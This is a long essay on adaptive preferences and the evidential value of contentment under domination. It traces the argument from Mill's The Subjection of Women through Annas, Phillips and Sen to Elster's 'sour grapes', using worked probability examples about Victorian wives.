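# Contentment under domination and adaptive preferences, from Mill to contemporary feminism

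## What a subordinate's contentment is supposed to show

Many people who live under another person's power say they are content with it. Wives have said so about husbands, servants about masters and subjects about kings, and those in power have usually been glad to repeat it. Philosophers and economists disagree about what such statements prove. Much of the modern argument concerns *adaptive preferences*, which in the broadest sense are preferences shaped by the limits of a person's options. Hugh Breakey's *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* describes the typical case as one in which people scale back their desires to match what they can probably, or at least possibly, get. The social theorist Jon Elster named the phenomenon in the early 1980s, and writers have since disagreed about what further conditions a preference must meet to count as adaptive.

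The question of what a subordinate's contentment shows is older than the term "adaptive preferences". The philosopher John Stuart Mill had to address this question in *The Subjection of Women* (1869) because defenders of male authority objected that women accepted that authority voluntarily.

### The wife who is happy to obey

One such woman might live in a comfortable English household in the 1850s. The law requires her to obey her husband, and her pleasures are either his gifts or depend on his goodwill. She has probably read the advice books for wives. The Spectator's *Mrs. Ellis's Wives of England*, an 1843 review of Sarah Stickney Ellis's manual for married women, reprints a passage that tells the new wife to expect to be "forgotten through the greater part of every day" and not to be jealous of the newspaper. The reviewer thought every family should own the book. When a visitor asks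 the wife whether she minds any of this, she says she is happy to obey.

Someone who wants to defend the marriage as it stands can build a good deal on her answer:

1. She does not protest.
2. So she is content.
3. So she is not badly off.
4. So she has consented.
5. So she is free, and her husband's rule over her is legitimate (he has a right to it).

Hardly anyone writes the argument out at this length. People tend to go straight from the first line to the last, and the version Mill set out to answer is one sentence long: women make no complaint and are consenting parties. But each line is a different claim from the one above it, and can be false even if the one above it is true.

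### How each step can fail

The visitor knows only that the wife answered politely in her own drawing room. She may have signed a petition the month before. The general claim that Victorian women did not protest was wrong. Mill reported that many thousands of women had recently petitioned Parliament for the vote, and that there were always plenty of wives who complained of ill usage.

A wife who keeps quiet acquiesces, meaning that she goes along with the arrangement without open protest, whatever she feels about it. She is content only if she actually feels satisfied with her situation, whether or not she says so. A wife whose husband beats her may acquiesce completely and be miserable. Mill observed that complaint provokes more ill usage than anything else does, and that a wife who proved her injury in court went back under the physical power of the man who had inflicted it. Wives therefore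 hardly ever used the laws that protected them, and those who did often begged the court to let the husband off. Enslaved people had a similar reason to say their masters were kind when strangers asked about them.

Silence is weaker evidence of contentment when complaining is dangerous, so it is weakest where the power over the silent person is greatest. Suppose that fifty of a hundred wives are content, and that the content ones never complain. If complaint is safe, perhaps five of the discontented wives stay silent, so fifty of the fifty-five silent wives, or 91 percent, are content. If complaint is dangerous, perhaps forty-five of the discontented wives stay silent, so only fifty of the ninety-five silent wives, about 53 percent, are content. In the second case, a wife's silence tells an observer almost nothing about whether she is content, because 50 percent of all the wives are. The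 numbers are invented, but the pattern holds generally.

A preference is also easily mistaken for contentment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparison, in which a person prefers X to Y. The beaten wife may well prefer staying to leaving with no income. That preference is real, and she may act on it every day, but she can rank staying above leaving while hating both.

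A wife who is sincerely content may still be badly off. The economist Amartya Sen pointed out that a person who is underfed, homeless and ill can score high on happiness if she has learned to want only what is realistic and to enjoy small mercies. Ingrid Robeyns quotes the remark in LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*. Virginia Woolf gave a more domestic example in her ideal Victorian wife, who took the leg when there was chicken and sat in the draught when there was one. Someone who thinks that a life goes well exactly as far as it feels good will answer that Sen's hungry, cheerful person is doing fine, or at least better than she looks. So people who agree on all the facts can still disagree about the step from contentment to well-being, unlike the earlier step from silence to contentment.

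Even if the wife is both content and well provided for, this does not show that she has consented to her position. To consent is to give someone a permission or an authority that one could have withheld. In *Of the Original Contract*, David Hume imagined a man who is carried aboard a ship while asleep and who must leap into the sea and drown if he wants to leave. It would be absurd to say that he freely consents to the captain's rule by staying on board. Adding a dry cabin and excellent dinners to Hume's example would not change this, because nobody ever asked the man whether he accepted the captain's rule.

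A. John Simmons (1979), in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, explains why people miss this point. The word "consent" sometimes means only an attitude of approval, and in that sense a contented subject does consent. But consent creates obligations only when it is an act, which may bind a person however he feels about it, so approval alone does not bind him. Silence can occasionally count as such an act. When the chair of a meeting asks for objections and pauses, those who say nothing have agreed. But silence counts only when people have been clearly presented with a choice, and Simmons thinks states almost never present their citizens with one.

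The Victorian wife is a harder case than the sleeping passenger because she said yes at her wedding. A critic can still ask what other options she had and whether the values behind her consent were her own. The second question concerns autonomy, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* describes as acting on motives, reasons or values that are one's own. The entry discusses the Deferential Wife, a character the philosopher Thomas Hill invented. She willingly buys the clothes her husband likes, invites the guests he wants and moves to whatever city suits his career, and she rarely forms interests of her own. Feminist philosophers disagree about whether she is autonomous, and some who strongly dislike her marriage still think she could be.

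Even if a subordinate's consent is real and her values are her own, it does not follow that she is free. A man who knowingly signs a contract to become another man's slave has consented, but he is still a slave. It is less clear whether the contract gives the master any right over him. Simmons reads John Locke, the seventeenth-century theorist of government by consent, as holding that a person can consent to arbitrary rule but that his consent does not bind him, because he would be giving away rights he does not have. Simmons himself thinks that consent to a tyranny can sometimes be binding.

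Domination is being subject to a power that can interfere at will and that one does not control, whether or not anyone uses it. Slavery is the clearest case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) lists tyranny and the power of men over women in patriarchal societies as other standard cases. On this definition, a gentle husband with the legal powers of a Victorian one still dominates his wife, though she may never have cause to notice.

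The wife in the drawing room may still be exactly as content as she says. Showing that an inference fails does not show that its conclusion is false, so anyone who claims that she is secretly unhappy, deprived or unfree needs evidence about her and her marriage.

### Who depends on the argument

Victorian husbands used this argument, but it still matters because parts of it are built into respectable ways of judging institutions.

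Welfarists hold that situations should be judged only by how much happiness or desire satisfaction they contain. Some utilitarians and many economists use a version that judges them by preference satisfaction. They need to infer well-being from contentment, or make a similar inference. An awkward consequence is that an institution can raise its score by getting people to want less as well as by giving them more of what they want.

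Those who judge by choice have a related problem, even if they ignore happiness scores. Some of them assess a society by people's capabilities, meaning what each person is really able to do or be, and let each person decide which to use. Robeyns points out that a woman may pass up an opportunity she has because she believes it is not for someone like her. The observer then records a free choice and, out of respect for it, does not investigate further.

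Theorists who base political authority on consent are tempted to find consent everywhere. James Miller, in *Consent*, notes that for Locke acquiescence counted as *tacit* consent. If that is right, almost every government that has lasted has the consent of its subjects. Jeremy Bentham mocked this reasoning in a passage that Simmons reprints. A judge had congratulated the English on living only under laws that have their "virtual consent", and Bentham has the Sultan of Morocco congratulate his people on the same thing, since he makes all the laws and is their virtual representative.

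The main parties to the dispute attack or defend different parts of the argument. Mill disputes its starting point, replying that many women do protest and that the rest acquiesce because men have trained them to, which is not consent. Elster, who uses the example of the fox who decides that the grapes out of his reach are sour, denies that satisfied wants count in favour of an arrangement when people have unknowingly reduced their wants to fit it. Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum reject the inference from feeling satisfied to faring well, and look at people's capabilities instead. The feminist philosopher Serene Khader rejects the same inference but, according to *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, treats the oppressed as agents who choose reasonably among the few options they have. The sceptics defend the inference, or at least doubt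 that adaptation is what undermines it. Dale Dorsey's *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* (2018) denies that adaptive preferences are a special moral category. Republicans, theorists who draw on a tradition that goes back to Rome, reject the argument's last step. In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (2024), Philip Pettit holds that a person subject to another's will is unfree even if that will is benevolent.

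### Complacency and paternalism

One mistake is for the visitor to take the wife's answer at face value and do nothing. If she is hungry, frightened or trapped, he has helped to keep her so and given her husband a defence. The danger is worst where the husband has done most to shape her wishes, because her praise of him will sound most sincere.

The other visitor decides that she cannot mean it, or that she means it only because others have moulded her. He is now claiming to know her good better than she does, which is paternalism. This should make him uneasy, since her husband claims the same thing. Isaiah Berlin warned against the most extreme form of paternalism, in which someone forces something on a person for her own good and then adds that this is not coercion, because she has willed it without knowing it (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's discussion of republican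 ideas of liberty).

Critics of adaptive preferences know that the charge of paternalism applies to them. Nussbaum admits that her list of central capabilities includes many things that women over the ages have not wanted for themselves, and some that many women do not pursue today. She answers in part that the political goal is to make these things available, so that each woman can choose whether to take them up. Theorists who measure well-being by desire face a version of the same problem. They can deal with adaptation by counting only desires that pass some stricter test, but *Well-being, preference formation and the danger of paternalism* points out that the stricter the test, the greater the worry that policy will override what people actually want. Khader argues in *Adaptive preferences* that defining an adaptive preference as a failure of autonomy makes it especially easy for outsiders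 to discount what deprived people say about their own lives.

The philosopher Uma Narayan's account of the Sufi Pirzadi women of India shows how an outsider can misjudge contentment. These women live in relative seclusion and veil in public. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on autonomy, they readily acknowledge that this severely limits their education and mobility and makes them dependent on male relatives. They also value the propriety that the veil signifies and the standing it gives them among other Muslim women. An outsider who attributed their attitude to indoctrination would have to explain why they recognize the disadvantages as well as he does.

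## Mill on acquiescence produced by training

Anyone who blames indoctrination for a subordinate's contentment ought to explain how the indoctrination works, and why it produces contentment instead of sullen obedience. Mill tried to explain both in the first chapter of *The Subjection of Women*. He thought that most women acquiesced in men's authority, and argued that they would have done so whether or not it was good for them. Mary Wollstonecraft had described what male power did to women's characters some eighty years before him. In a lecture on Mill's book, the political theorist Anne Phillips (2019) calls Wollstonecraft's language almost misogynist.

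### Why the wife does not rebel

Mill begins by conceding that custom and general feeling should settle the question of male authority against him unless he can show that they arose for some reason other than being right. He compares this to proving that someone has tampered with the judge. So he has to explain why nearly everyone, including women, accepted male authority, in a way that holds even if male authority is bad.

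Part of the explanation is the wife's situation. Serfs who hated their lord could complain to each other when he was out of earshot. A wife lives under the eye of one of the masters, is closer to him than to any other woman, and has the strongest reasons to keep his favour. Rulers often defeat political movements by bribing some leaders and frightening others. Each woman, Mill wrote, is in a chronic state of "bribery and intimidation combined". If she rebels, she gives up most of the comforts of her own life, while most of any gains go to other women.

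Mill also argues that every man has a stake in men's power over women, the farm labourer as much as the nobleman, whereas an absolute monarchy gratifies one person. When Phillips first read Mill in the 1970s, she saw him as a liberal feminist, mainly concerned with unfair laws. She now thinks this passage is closer to radical feminism, which holds that men's power over women keeps women down and that bad laws are only part of the problem.

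A wife in this position may see it clearly and conclude that she is better off keeping quiet, without anyone having changed how she thinks. Bribery and intimidation can therefore explain why she acquiesces, but Mill still has to explain why she might be content.

### The claim that women consent

Men defended their authority over women as natural. Mill answers that every ruling class has thought the same of its own authority, including the slaveowners of the American South, and that people tend to call a thing unnatural when they are merely unused to it. He gives the example of people in distant countries, who could hardly believe that England had a queen.

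The next defence is that men do not rule by force, since women accept their rule voluntarily and are "consenting parties" to it. Mill first disputes the facts. Thousands of women had petitioned for the vote, and women had protested in print for as long as they had been able to publish. They were demanding the same schooling as men and entry to the professions, and similar movements had started in France, Italy, Switzerland and Russia. This evidence refutes the claim that women in general consent. Most women had signed no petition, but Mill says that no one can know how many of them silently wanted the same things.

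Mill then uses history to explain why the discontented might not ask for much. When Simon de Montfort summoned the commons to Parliament in the thirteenth century, none of them dreamed of appointing ministers or dictating policy to the king. They wanted relief from arbitrary taxes and bullying royal officers. Mill generalizes that people under any long-established power first complain about how their rulers use it, and only later about the power itself. He places the wives who complained of their own husbands, at the risk of worse treatment, at the same stage as de Montfort's commons.

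This is the weakest of his replies. A tenant who complains about a leaking roof may have no objection to landlords, and many complaints about abuse never grow into objections to the power being abused. Julia Annas, in *Mill and the Subjection of Women* (1977), points out that Mill has no direct evidence that wives would object to men's power in general if men had not trained them to be submissive. He argues by analogy with other subject classes and has to assume that the future will resemble the past. He did not foresee, for instance, that fascist governments would take away rights women had already won.

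### How to get a willing subordinate

Mill's account of contentment starts from the observation that husbands usually want affection from their wives as well as work. A plantation owner needs only work from his slaves and can get it by frightening them. Mill says that men wished to have "not a forced slave but a willing one", and that they used education because fear cannot produce willingness. From their earliest years, girls learned that a good woman submits and lives for others, and that this is her nature. The only affections they were allowed were for a man and his children.

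Lessons of this kind often fail, as anyone who has tried to lecture a child knows. Mill thinks these succeeded because three other things were pushing the same way:

1. Women are attracted to men, and men to women.
2. A wife depends on her husband for every pleasure and privilege she has.
3. She can generally get respect, and anything else an ambitious person might want, only through him.

A girl who understands this will want above all to be attractive to men. It would be a miracle, Mill says, if girls' education had not come to centre on it. Men then needed only to let it be known that they found meekness attractive. A young woman who practised meekness was pursuing love, comfort and social position by the only route open to her, and after enough practice she might no longer have been able to tell the meekness from her own character. Riley (2020), in *Mill's Radical Liberal Feminism*, reports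 that Martha Nussbaum was astonished to find a Victorian author claiming that male power reaches into women's fantasies and desires. She regards this claim as a central insight of the radical feminists Catharine MacKinnon and Andrea Dworkin, who wrote more than a century later.

Mill asks readers who think women are born acquiescent to imagine the same training applied to men. In his example, every young serf grows up with the single aim of winning a lord's personal favour, and with it a place in his household and a share of his affections. The most gifted serfs can hope for the best lords. Once a serf succeeds, he is cut off from every interest that does not centre on his master. Mill suggests that serfs and lords would then seem as different as men and women do now, and that all but a few thinkers would believe the difference was natural.

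Mill's readers already believed that serfs and lords had the same nature, so they had to attribute any difference between them in the imagined case to training. That made it harder for them to treat the visible difference between husbands and wives as proof of a difference in nature. But the serfs are imaginary and Mill supplies the result of the experiment himself, so he can show only that training might be enough to explain what people saw, not that it was the actual cause.

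Mill makes the same point with the image of a tree. A gardener keeps half of it in a hothouse and packs ice round the other half, so some shoots grow luxuriantly and others wither. Men have treated women's capacities like this, Mill says, and then lazily assume that the tree grew into that shape by itself. He counts as natural only those differences between the sexes that upbringing and circumstances can't explain. Nobody had worked out which those were, because hardly anyone had studied how circumstances form character, and Mill admits that for the time being people could only conjecture.

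If nobody knows how character forms, as Mill admits, then nobody, including Mill, knows that men's teaching made wives content. Mill also wavers over how deliberate the teaching was. The men who put "everything in practice" to enslave women's minds sound like conspirators, whereas the gardener has not noticed what he is doing. The difference matters because Elster later described wants that shrink to fit a person's options without anyone planning it, and a Victorian wife's wants might have shrunk this way even if no moralist had ever preached at her. Riley similarly argues that fear may lead people in someone else's power to adapt their preferences in order to survive, even if that person never visibly interferes with them. Mill's argument requires only that whatever made wives content would have done so as readily in a bad arrangement as in a good one, whether or not anyone planned it.

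### What a wife's praise is worth

Mill says that the little testimony women had given about themselves was "mostly suborned", as when a witness is induced to give false evidence. Not all of them were lying, in his view, since people tend to show their best side to someone they look up to, often without realizing it. Affectionate fathers, for example, fail to notice things about their sons that all the sons' friends know. A wife has the same tendency, and she has also learned that it is her duty to let her husband see only what is agreeable to him. Mill concludes that people hardly ever know each other thoroughly unless they are both intimate and equal. He thinks one can usually guess what a man's wife is like from his opinions about women in general, since she is the only woman he has studied.

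Women's books were not much better as evidence, because their authors depended on men for success. *Enfranchisement of Women* had already made this complaint in 1851. Mill published the essay under his own name, but he and most scholars of his work attribute it to his wife, Harriet Taylor Mill. She says that nobody expects a talented man whom the aristocracy flatters and supports to lead a democratic movement, and that successful literary women are just as unlikely to take up the cause of women. She compares women's declarations of satisfaction to the speeches of men who, about to be executed, professed their love for the king who had unjustly condemned them. On this view, Sarah Ellis's manual for wives would be weak evidence, because Ellis had a stake in what she wrote.

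A wife's statement that she is content is weak evidence that she is, as an invented example shows. Suppose 1,000 wives live under conditions like those Mill describes, and half of them are contented. When a visitor asks, 95 percent of the contented wives say they are content, and so do 85 percent of the discontented ones, who fear losing their comforts. The rest protest. Of the 900 wives who say they are content, 475 are, or about 53 percent, compared with 50 percent of all the wives.

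| | Say they are content | Protest |
|---|---|---|
| 500 contented wives | 475 | 25 |
| 500 discontented wives | 425 | 75 |
| Chance that a wife who gives this answer is contented | 53% | 25% |

The visitor starts out thinking that a wife is as likely to be contented as discontented. If she tells him that she is content, he should raise the probability that she is to only about 53 percent. If she protests, he should think it 75 percent likely that she is discontented. A protest is stronger evidence because wives suffer for protesting, so few do it without a reason. The 25 contented wives who protest might be doing so on behalf of their neighbours.

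Asking more wives helps less than one might expect. Under the same assumptions, if 92 percent of a large group say that they are content, 70 percent really are, but if 88 percent say so, only 30 percent are. A survey-taker would therefore have to know very precisely how often discontented wives hide their feelings. If he believes that 85 percent of them do when the true figure is 88 percent, and 90 percent of all wives surveyed say that they are content, he will conclude that half really are, when the real share is about 29 percent.

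Praise given under domination can be weak evidence of contentment. If a protest makes discontent more likely, the absence of a protest must make it at least slightly less likely. In the example, the wife's praise raises the probability that she is content by three percentage points. Anyone who takes protest to show misery and praise to show brainwashing holds a theory that no answer could count against. Mill has good grounds for giving such praise very little weight, but not for treating it as a sign of oppression, which his comparison with condemned men comes close to doing.

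Praise, like silence, is better evidence when it is safe to complain. If each wife had her own income and could leave, so that only 20 percent of the discontented still claimed to be content, the same words should raise the visitor's confidence that a wife is content from 50 to about 83 percent. On Mill's account, then, the way to get better evidence about what women feel is to make it safe for them to talk.

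The discussion so far concerns wives who hide what they feel. A wife whose training has worked is telling the truth when she says that she is content, but her contentment is weak evidence that the marriage suits her. If her upbringing would have made her about equally content in a marriage that did not suit her, her contentment cannot help anyone decide whether this one does.

### Hobson's choice

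After arguing that men do not know what women are like and that women's own reports are unreliable, Mill says that nobody needs this knowledge to decide what women should do. That question rests with "women themselves", who will settle it by experience, since the only way to find out what people can do is to let them try. He argues that there is no need to forbid women jobs they are unable to do, just as no law is needed to ensure that blacksmiths have strong arms. Women will lose out in competition for jobs they do less well than men.

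Mill finds it suspicious that men called marriage and motherhood women's natural vocation but shut women out of nearly every other way of earning a living. The navy used to force men to serve on the ground that they would not volunteer, and the obvious retort was that it should try paying them properly. Men who bar women from other work similarly seem to believe that too few women would marry on the terms men offer. They leave women with "Hobson's choice", which means taking what is offered or going without. *Enfranchisement of Women* argues more briefly that if women naturally preferred their dependent state, nobody would need to enforce it by law.

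Most women's lack of interest in an occupation would not by itself show that a law barring them from it was unnecessary. Most people have no wish to commit murder, and legislators forbid it because of the few who do. A defender of the old laws could say that they were aimed at the few women who did not share the usual preference. But then he has to explain what harm those women would do as doctors or members of Parliament, and can no longer cite the majority's contentment as a reason for stopping them. Mill adds that excluding even one fit person in a dozen years is a real loss, while excluding thousands of unfit ones gains nothing, because there are always plenty of unfit men to choose from.

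Hobson's choice also limits what a woman's decision to marry shows about her preferences. If her alternative was poverty, it shows little more than that she preferred marriage to poverty. She also could not bargain over the terms. The political theorist Carole Pateman, whose argument Riley summarizes, points out that lawmakers and churches fixed them in advance, so the couple had no right to write their own contract.

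Mill ends the chapter with sarcastic advice to men. If they are determined to be despots at home, he says, they are quite right to leave women no alternative, but they should never have let women have a literary education, because women who read, and even more those who write, disturb such a system.

### A master who governs well

The argument so far has concerned husbands who might hit their wives or cut off their allowances. Some husbands would never do either, and some might manage a wife's affairs better than she could. In chapter 4 Mill asks whether a man would accept such an arrangement for himself. When other people complain that they have no say in their own affairs, a man tends to ask what harm they have suffered, and he thinks them peevish if they can't point to any. But if someone set a tutor over him, he would resent being shut out of the decisions even if the tutor never made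 a mistake. Mill says no citizen of a free country would give up his freedom in return for "good and skilful administration". He asks his male readers to remember leaving boyhood and the control of elders who loved them, and whether they then felt twice as much alive. He says women feel all this just as strongly, because freedom is the first and strongest want of human nature after food and clothing.

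This is hard to reconcile with what he says elsewhere in the same chapter. While criticizing ladies' charities, Mill writes that a woman who is content with her lot cannot appreciate the value of self-dependence, since she has never had it or been taught it. His partial answer is that women learn to suppress the desire for freedom, which then comes out as a desire for power over other people. He traces women's love of dress and display to this. But his first chapter gives another reason for a woman to care about her looks, which is that almost everything she could want came to her through a man she had attracted. Her love of dress is therefore poor evidence of a suppressed desire for freedom. His appeal to men's memories of growing up is better evidence, though it shows how people feel after leaving someone's control, which a contented wife has never done.

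Mill had taken the case of a perfect ruler further in 1861, in *Considerations on Representative Government*. He examined the common saying that despotism would be the best form of government if a good despot could be guaranteed. For the sake of argument, he granted good laws, honest judges, light taxes and the best men in every post. He also granted that the despot could supervise all this, though he pointed out that no real king would have enough hours in the day. The result is one man of "superhuman mental activity" running all the affairs of a passive people. This is benevolent rule, meaning domination by someone who uses his power for the good of the people he rules, in about as pure a form as anyone has described.

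Mill objects to what a good despotism does to its subjects. Hardly anyone thinks hard about public matters when his thinking can have no effect, so everyone except officials and a few scholars gives it up. Their feelings narrow too, because people come to care about things by doing something for them, and someone with nothing to do for his country will not care about it. They turn to their incomes and then to their amusements. Their minds are "formed by, and consenting to" the surrender of their own energies. A ruler who looked for discontent would find none, because his own rule would have removed it. Mill concludes that in a fairly advanced country a good despotism does more harm than a bad one, because it saps people's energy more. He thought the Romans would have had the spirit to resist the cruel emperor Tiberius if two generations of mild rule, begun by Augustus, had not softened them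 first.

Mill thinks that even if a good despot tried to avoid this by allowing a free press and elected councils, public opinion would sooner or later turn against him on something. If he gave way, he would have become a constitutional king. If he did not, he would have to crush the opposition or face a lasting quarrel with his people. Until then, they would have their liberty only as long as he chose to allow it. Mill had faced this problem himself when he married Harriet Taylor. Before the wedding, he wrote a formal protest against the powers that the law was about to give him over her. He had no legal means of giving them up, so he promised never to use them, in a過passage that Riley quotes.

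A despot might also educate his people, which Mill says would be his best excuse. But an education that makes people more than machines will eventually make them want to control their own lives. The Jesuits taught the French philosophers of the eighteenth century, who became rebels. Mill's joke about women who read makes the same point. If he is right, contentment that lasts for generations under a benevolent ruler suggests that the ruler has not really educated anyone. But Mill's evidence for this general law about human beings is weak, since it comes from only one religious order and one empire.

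Mill opposed men's absolute power over women but made a large exception for colonial rule. He worked for the East India Company from the age of seventeen until 1858, and Phillips notes that he favoured "a vigorous despotism" for peoples he thought not yet ready to govern themselves. He had seen that giving men absolute power over women does not make them use it for women's improvement, yet for much of his life he trusted colonial officials to do better. Phillips adds that he may have lost some of this confidence in his later years. Both views rest on the premise that circumstances form character. Someone who decides that a people's present wishes are only the product of their circumstances can use that as a reason to free them or to go on ruling them until they improve.

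### Leaving the decision to women

Annas thinks that Mill is confused in discounting what women now say they want while also leaving the question to them, and that this confusion runs through the whole book. She distinguishes two ways of objecting to women's position. A reformer says that many women are able to do what men do and resent being kept out, so letting them in would satisfy desires they already have. A radical says that most women lack such ambitions because the system has suppressed them, and that justice requires changing the system whatever women now want. In chapter 1 Mill is a radical and explains women's present desires away. By chapter 3 he is praising women as they are and recommending them for public office because they are intuitive and practical. Annas says he is not entitled to this if nobody knows what women are really like. In chapter 4 he complains that women's narrow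 outlook drags their husbands down, which makes his earlier eagerness to employ them odd.

Annas also argues that Mill, as a utilitarian, has no right to discount desires produced by training. Some men want an obedient wife and some women want to be one. Satisfying those desires makes people happy, so a utilitarian who goes by people's actual desires must count them. Mill's *Utilitarianism* offers part of a reply, since it says that the better of two pleasures is the one preferred by those who know both. The contented wife knows only one, so her preference doesn't settle which life is better, but her present happiness still counts. Mill has to show that she would be happier with more freedom, which is a prediction. Annas finds that he supports it by appealing to a natural desire for freedom, after forbidding his opponents to appeal to women's nature. In her phrase, nature comes back in "by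 the back door". She allows that he might escape the charge by separating very general facts about human beings from superficial observations of Victorian wives, though he never does so clearly.

Annas prefers *Enfranchisement of Women* because it is bolder. In it, Harriet Taylor Mill accepts for the sake of argument that women do not want emancipation, but denies that this matters. She says that Asian women in seclusion take pride in it and are shocked by women who go about unveiled, but might still enjoy freedom if they had it. Her argument is more coherent, as Annas says, but also more dangerous, because *Enfranchisement of Women* makes the same argument about "savages of the forest" and civilization, which many colonial governors would have accepted.

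On the narrower question of whether women can be the judges, Mill seems to deserve more credit than Annas gives him. He distrusts what women say before they have tried anything else, but he proposes to trust what they choose afterwards. Similarly, an employer might reasonably ignore a trainee's opinion of a job she has never done and take it very seriously a year later. Mill also does not ask anyone to overrule the contented wife in the meantime, since opening the medical schools does not oblige her to become a doctor.

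The difficulty is that the women who take part in the trial will have had the old upbringing. Mill partly sees this, since he says that women's opinions will remain largely artificial until society lets them develop as freely as men, and that the change can only be gradual. Annas thinks he badly underestimated how much would have to change, including what schoolbooks teach small children. She cites a newspaper report from 1963, almost a century after Mill's book, about a Birmingham tea factory where 470 workers, 300 of them women, walked out because a forewoman had reprimanded a workman. Changing attitudes like the strikers' might take a lot of interference in people's lives, which Mill, who objected even to laws against drink, would have disliked.

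Phillips has a similar worry. Mill expected that most women, once free, would still choose to be wives and mothers, and this did not trouble him. She thinks he pictured subjection too much as a matter of masters and the laws that serve them, and so missed how far people subject themselves by following the norms they grew up with. Riley defends Mill on grounds of liberty, arguing that he wanted couples to have the utmost latitude in dividing their work and that there is nothing wrong with a wife freely deciding to stay at home. That is a good answer to anyone who wants to stop her, but it does not meet Phillips's point, because a woman's upbringing can largely determine a choice she has every right to make.

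Mill never says how long the trial must last or how anyone would know whether it had been fair. Without some test, his followers could dismiss any unwelcome result by saying that the training had not yet worn off, and his opponents could say the question was settled after ten years. Later researchers have been able to compare what women say and think as laws and schools changed, which is closer to the experiment he asked for than anything available in 1869.

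## Elster on wants that shrink to fit the options

Mill proposed to set aside what women said they wanted until they had tried something else, but many later utilitarians and economists took people's wants as given. Elster asked them to justify this in *Sour grapes*, a 1982 essay that he reworked for a book the next year. Why should a government choosing between two policies pick the one that satisfies more wants, if people have already reduced their wants to what they expect to get?

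Elster's example is the fox in the fable, who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. A utilitarian who counts satisfied wants will see no loss in keeping the fox away from the grapes for good, because he does not want them. But the fox thinks they are sour only because he is convinced that he will never eat them, so his opinion is a poor reason for keeping him away. Elster thought that every version of utilitarianism has this problem, and that John Rawls's theory of justice could easily run into it too. Rawls distributes basic goods such as income and liberty instead of satisfaction, but he still needs people's preferences to compare some bundles of goods.

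### What happens to the fox

Elster uses "adaptive preference" more narrowly than most later writers. Wanting a great many things one cannot have is a strain, and in his account a person may escape it by turning against what is out of reach, without intending to or noticing. He calls this a causal process and compares it to what the psychologist Leon Festinger called the reduction of cognitive dissonance, in which people ease the discomfort of attitudes that clash.

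There are several other ways a person can come to want only what she has, and Elster thinks some of them, such as learning, are harmless. A farm labourer who did not want to move to the city may prefer it once he lives there. Sending him back to the farm will restore his old preference if he has merely got used to the city, but will not by itself do so if he has learned what city life is like. Utilitarians can give extra weight to the wants of someone who has tried both lives, and Elster thinks they should. But if the labourer will end up preferring whichever place he is put in, his preferences cannot help anyone decide where he should live.

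People also limit their own options on purpose, which Elster calls precommitment. Some couples marry partly so that neither can leave on a whim. They wanted to stay together before they closed off the alternatives, so the match between what they want and what they can have is not suspicious. Elster also uses this question of which came first to answer a familiar defence of rulers, that subjects who praise their ruler must have wanted one. He follows the historian Paul Veyne in arguing that subjects in the ancient world submitted first and glorified their rulers later. Elster says that oppressed people may come up with a justification for their oppression even though they did not bring it about.

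Wishful thinking is harder to distinguish from adaptation. A man who fails to get a promotion may tell himself that his superiors fear his ability, which is a mistake about the facts, or that the top job is not worth having, which is a change in what he values. The fable fits Elster's account awkwardly, because the fox seems to be mistaken about the facts. In La Fontaine's French version, he says the grapes are too green when they are not. Elster admits this, but means the fable to stand for cases in which the fox's tastes change.

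The same man might instead see why he is miserable and deliberately learn to enjoy the leisure his lesser job allows. Elster calls this character planning. The man acts on a second-order desire, a desire about which desires to have, as the Stoics and Buddhists recommended. An epigraph in Elster's 1983 book *Sour grapes* comes from the economist Serge-Christophe Kolm, who remarks that the fox would have been a good Buddhist if he had seen through his desire instead of deceiving himself about the grapes. Elster thinks the results often differ too. A planner tends to raise his opinion of what he has, while adaptation tends to lower a person's opinion of what he lacks, and to go too far. For example, a man in a less than perfect marriage can cultivate the good points of the woman who accepted him or dwell on the defects of those who did not.

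### How to recognize an adapted want

Two people may want the same thing, one because she adapted and the other because she likes it, so Elster needed a way to tell them apart. The most direct test is to give the option back. If the fox likes grapes again as soon as someone lowers the vine, he had adapted. But the test is not conclusive, since addicts keep their new wants when their circumstances change back, even though they have not learned anything. It is also little help to a visitor who wants to know today whether a contented wife has adapted and cannot change the marriage laws.

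Elster therefore looks for evidence in the options a person has now. If she wants to do something, is free to do it and knows that she is free not to, necessity cannot have shaped her want, though many other disreputable causes might have. If she has no choice, her other wants can provide evidence. Someone who wants many things she cannot get evidently does not habitually adjust her wants to her options, so it is more believable that she likes the one option she has. Elster is suspicious when the best thing people can imagine is also the best thing they can have.

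Elster also suggests, tentatively, that a change of options should never reverse a preference. A fox who gives up on grapes may stop caring whether he gets grapes or raspberries, but that gives him no reason to start preferring strawberries to raspberries if he once preferred raspberries. Elster's other example is a man who would rather be free than be a prisoner in a concentration camp, and would rather be a prisoner than a guard. Once inside, he comes to rank being a guard first, being free second and being a prisoner last. If he had become indifferent between freedom and imprisonment and still ranked both above being a guard, Elster would credit him with truly Stoic self-mastery.

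This last test would also catch people who have simply learned from experience. A woman who tries a job she expected to hate and finds that she loves it has reversed her preference, but Elster thinks social decisions should rest on exactly this sort of learning. An observer therefore needs to rule out learning before treating the reversal as a sign of adaptation.

### Freedom to do what one wants

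Adaptation is also a problem for defining freedom as being able to do what one wants. Isaiah Berlin had pointed out that, on this definition, someone could free people by conditioning them to lose the desires he had decided not to satisfy. Berlin concluded that freedom depends more on how many options a person has and how important they are, whether or not she wants them now.

Elster keeps wants in the definition of freedom but counts only autonomous ones, so that a free person is free to do everything she autonomously wants to do. He admits that he cannot say what makes a want autonomous and can only list ways in which wants fail to be. For practical purposes he says that, other things being equal, a person's freedom depends on the number and importance of the things that she wants to do, is free to do and is free not to do. A wife who likes staying at home and could take a job is therefore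 freer than one who likes staying at home and could not, even if they spend their days identically. If neither could take a job but one of them also wants a vote she does not have, Elster would say that she is more likely to be free than the other. He knows this sounds paradoxical, but he takes her unsatisfied want as a sign that her satisfied ones are autonomous.

*Adaptive preferences, self-expression and preference-based freedom rankings* defends the simpler approach of measuring freedom by what people prefer all things considered. It argues that these preferences still carry information about whether having an option matters to a person's self-expression. For instance, a woman who doesn't like grapes might still mind that someone has forbidden them. But a woman who has adapted thoroughly may no longer mind the ban either.

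### The ruler who takes away the grapes

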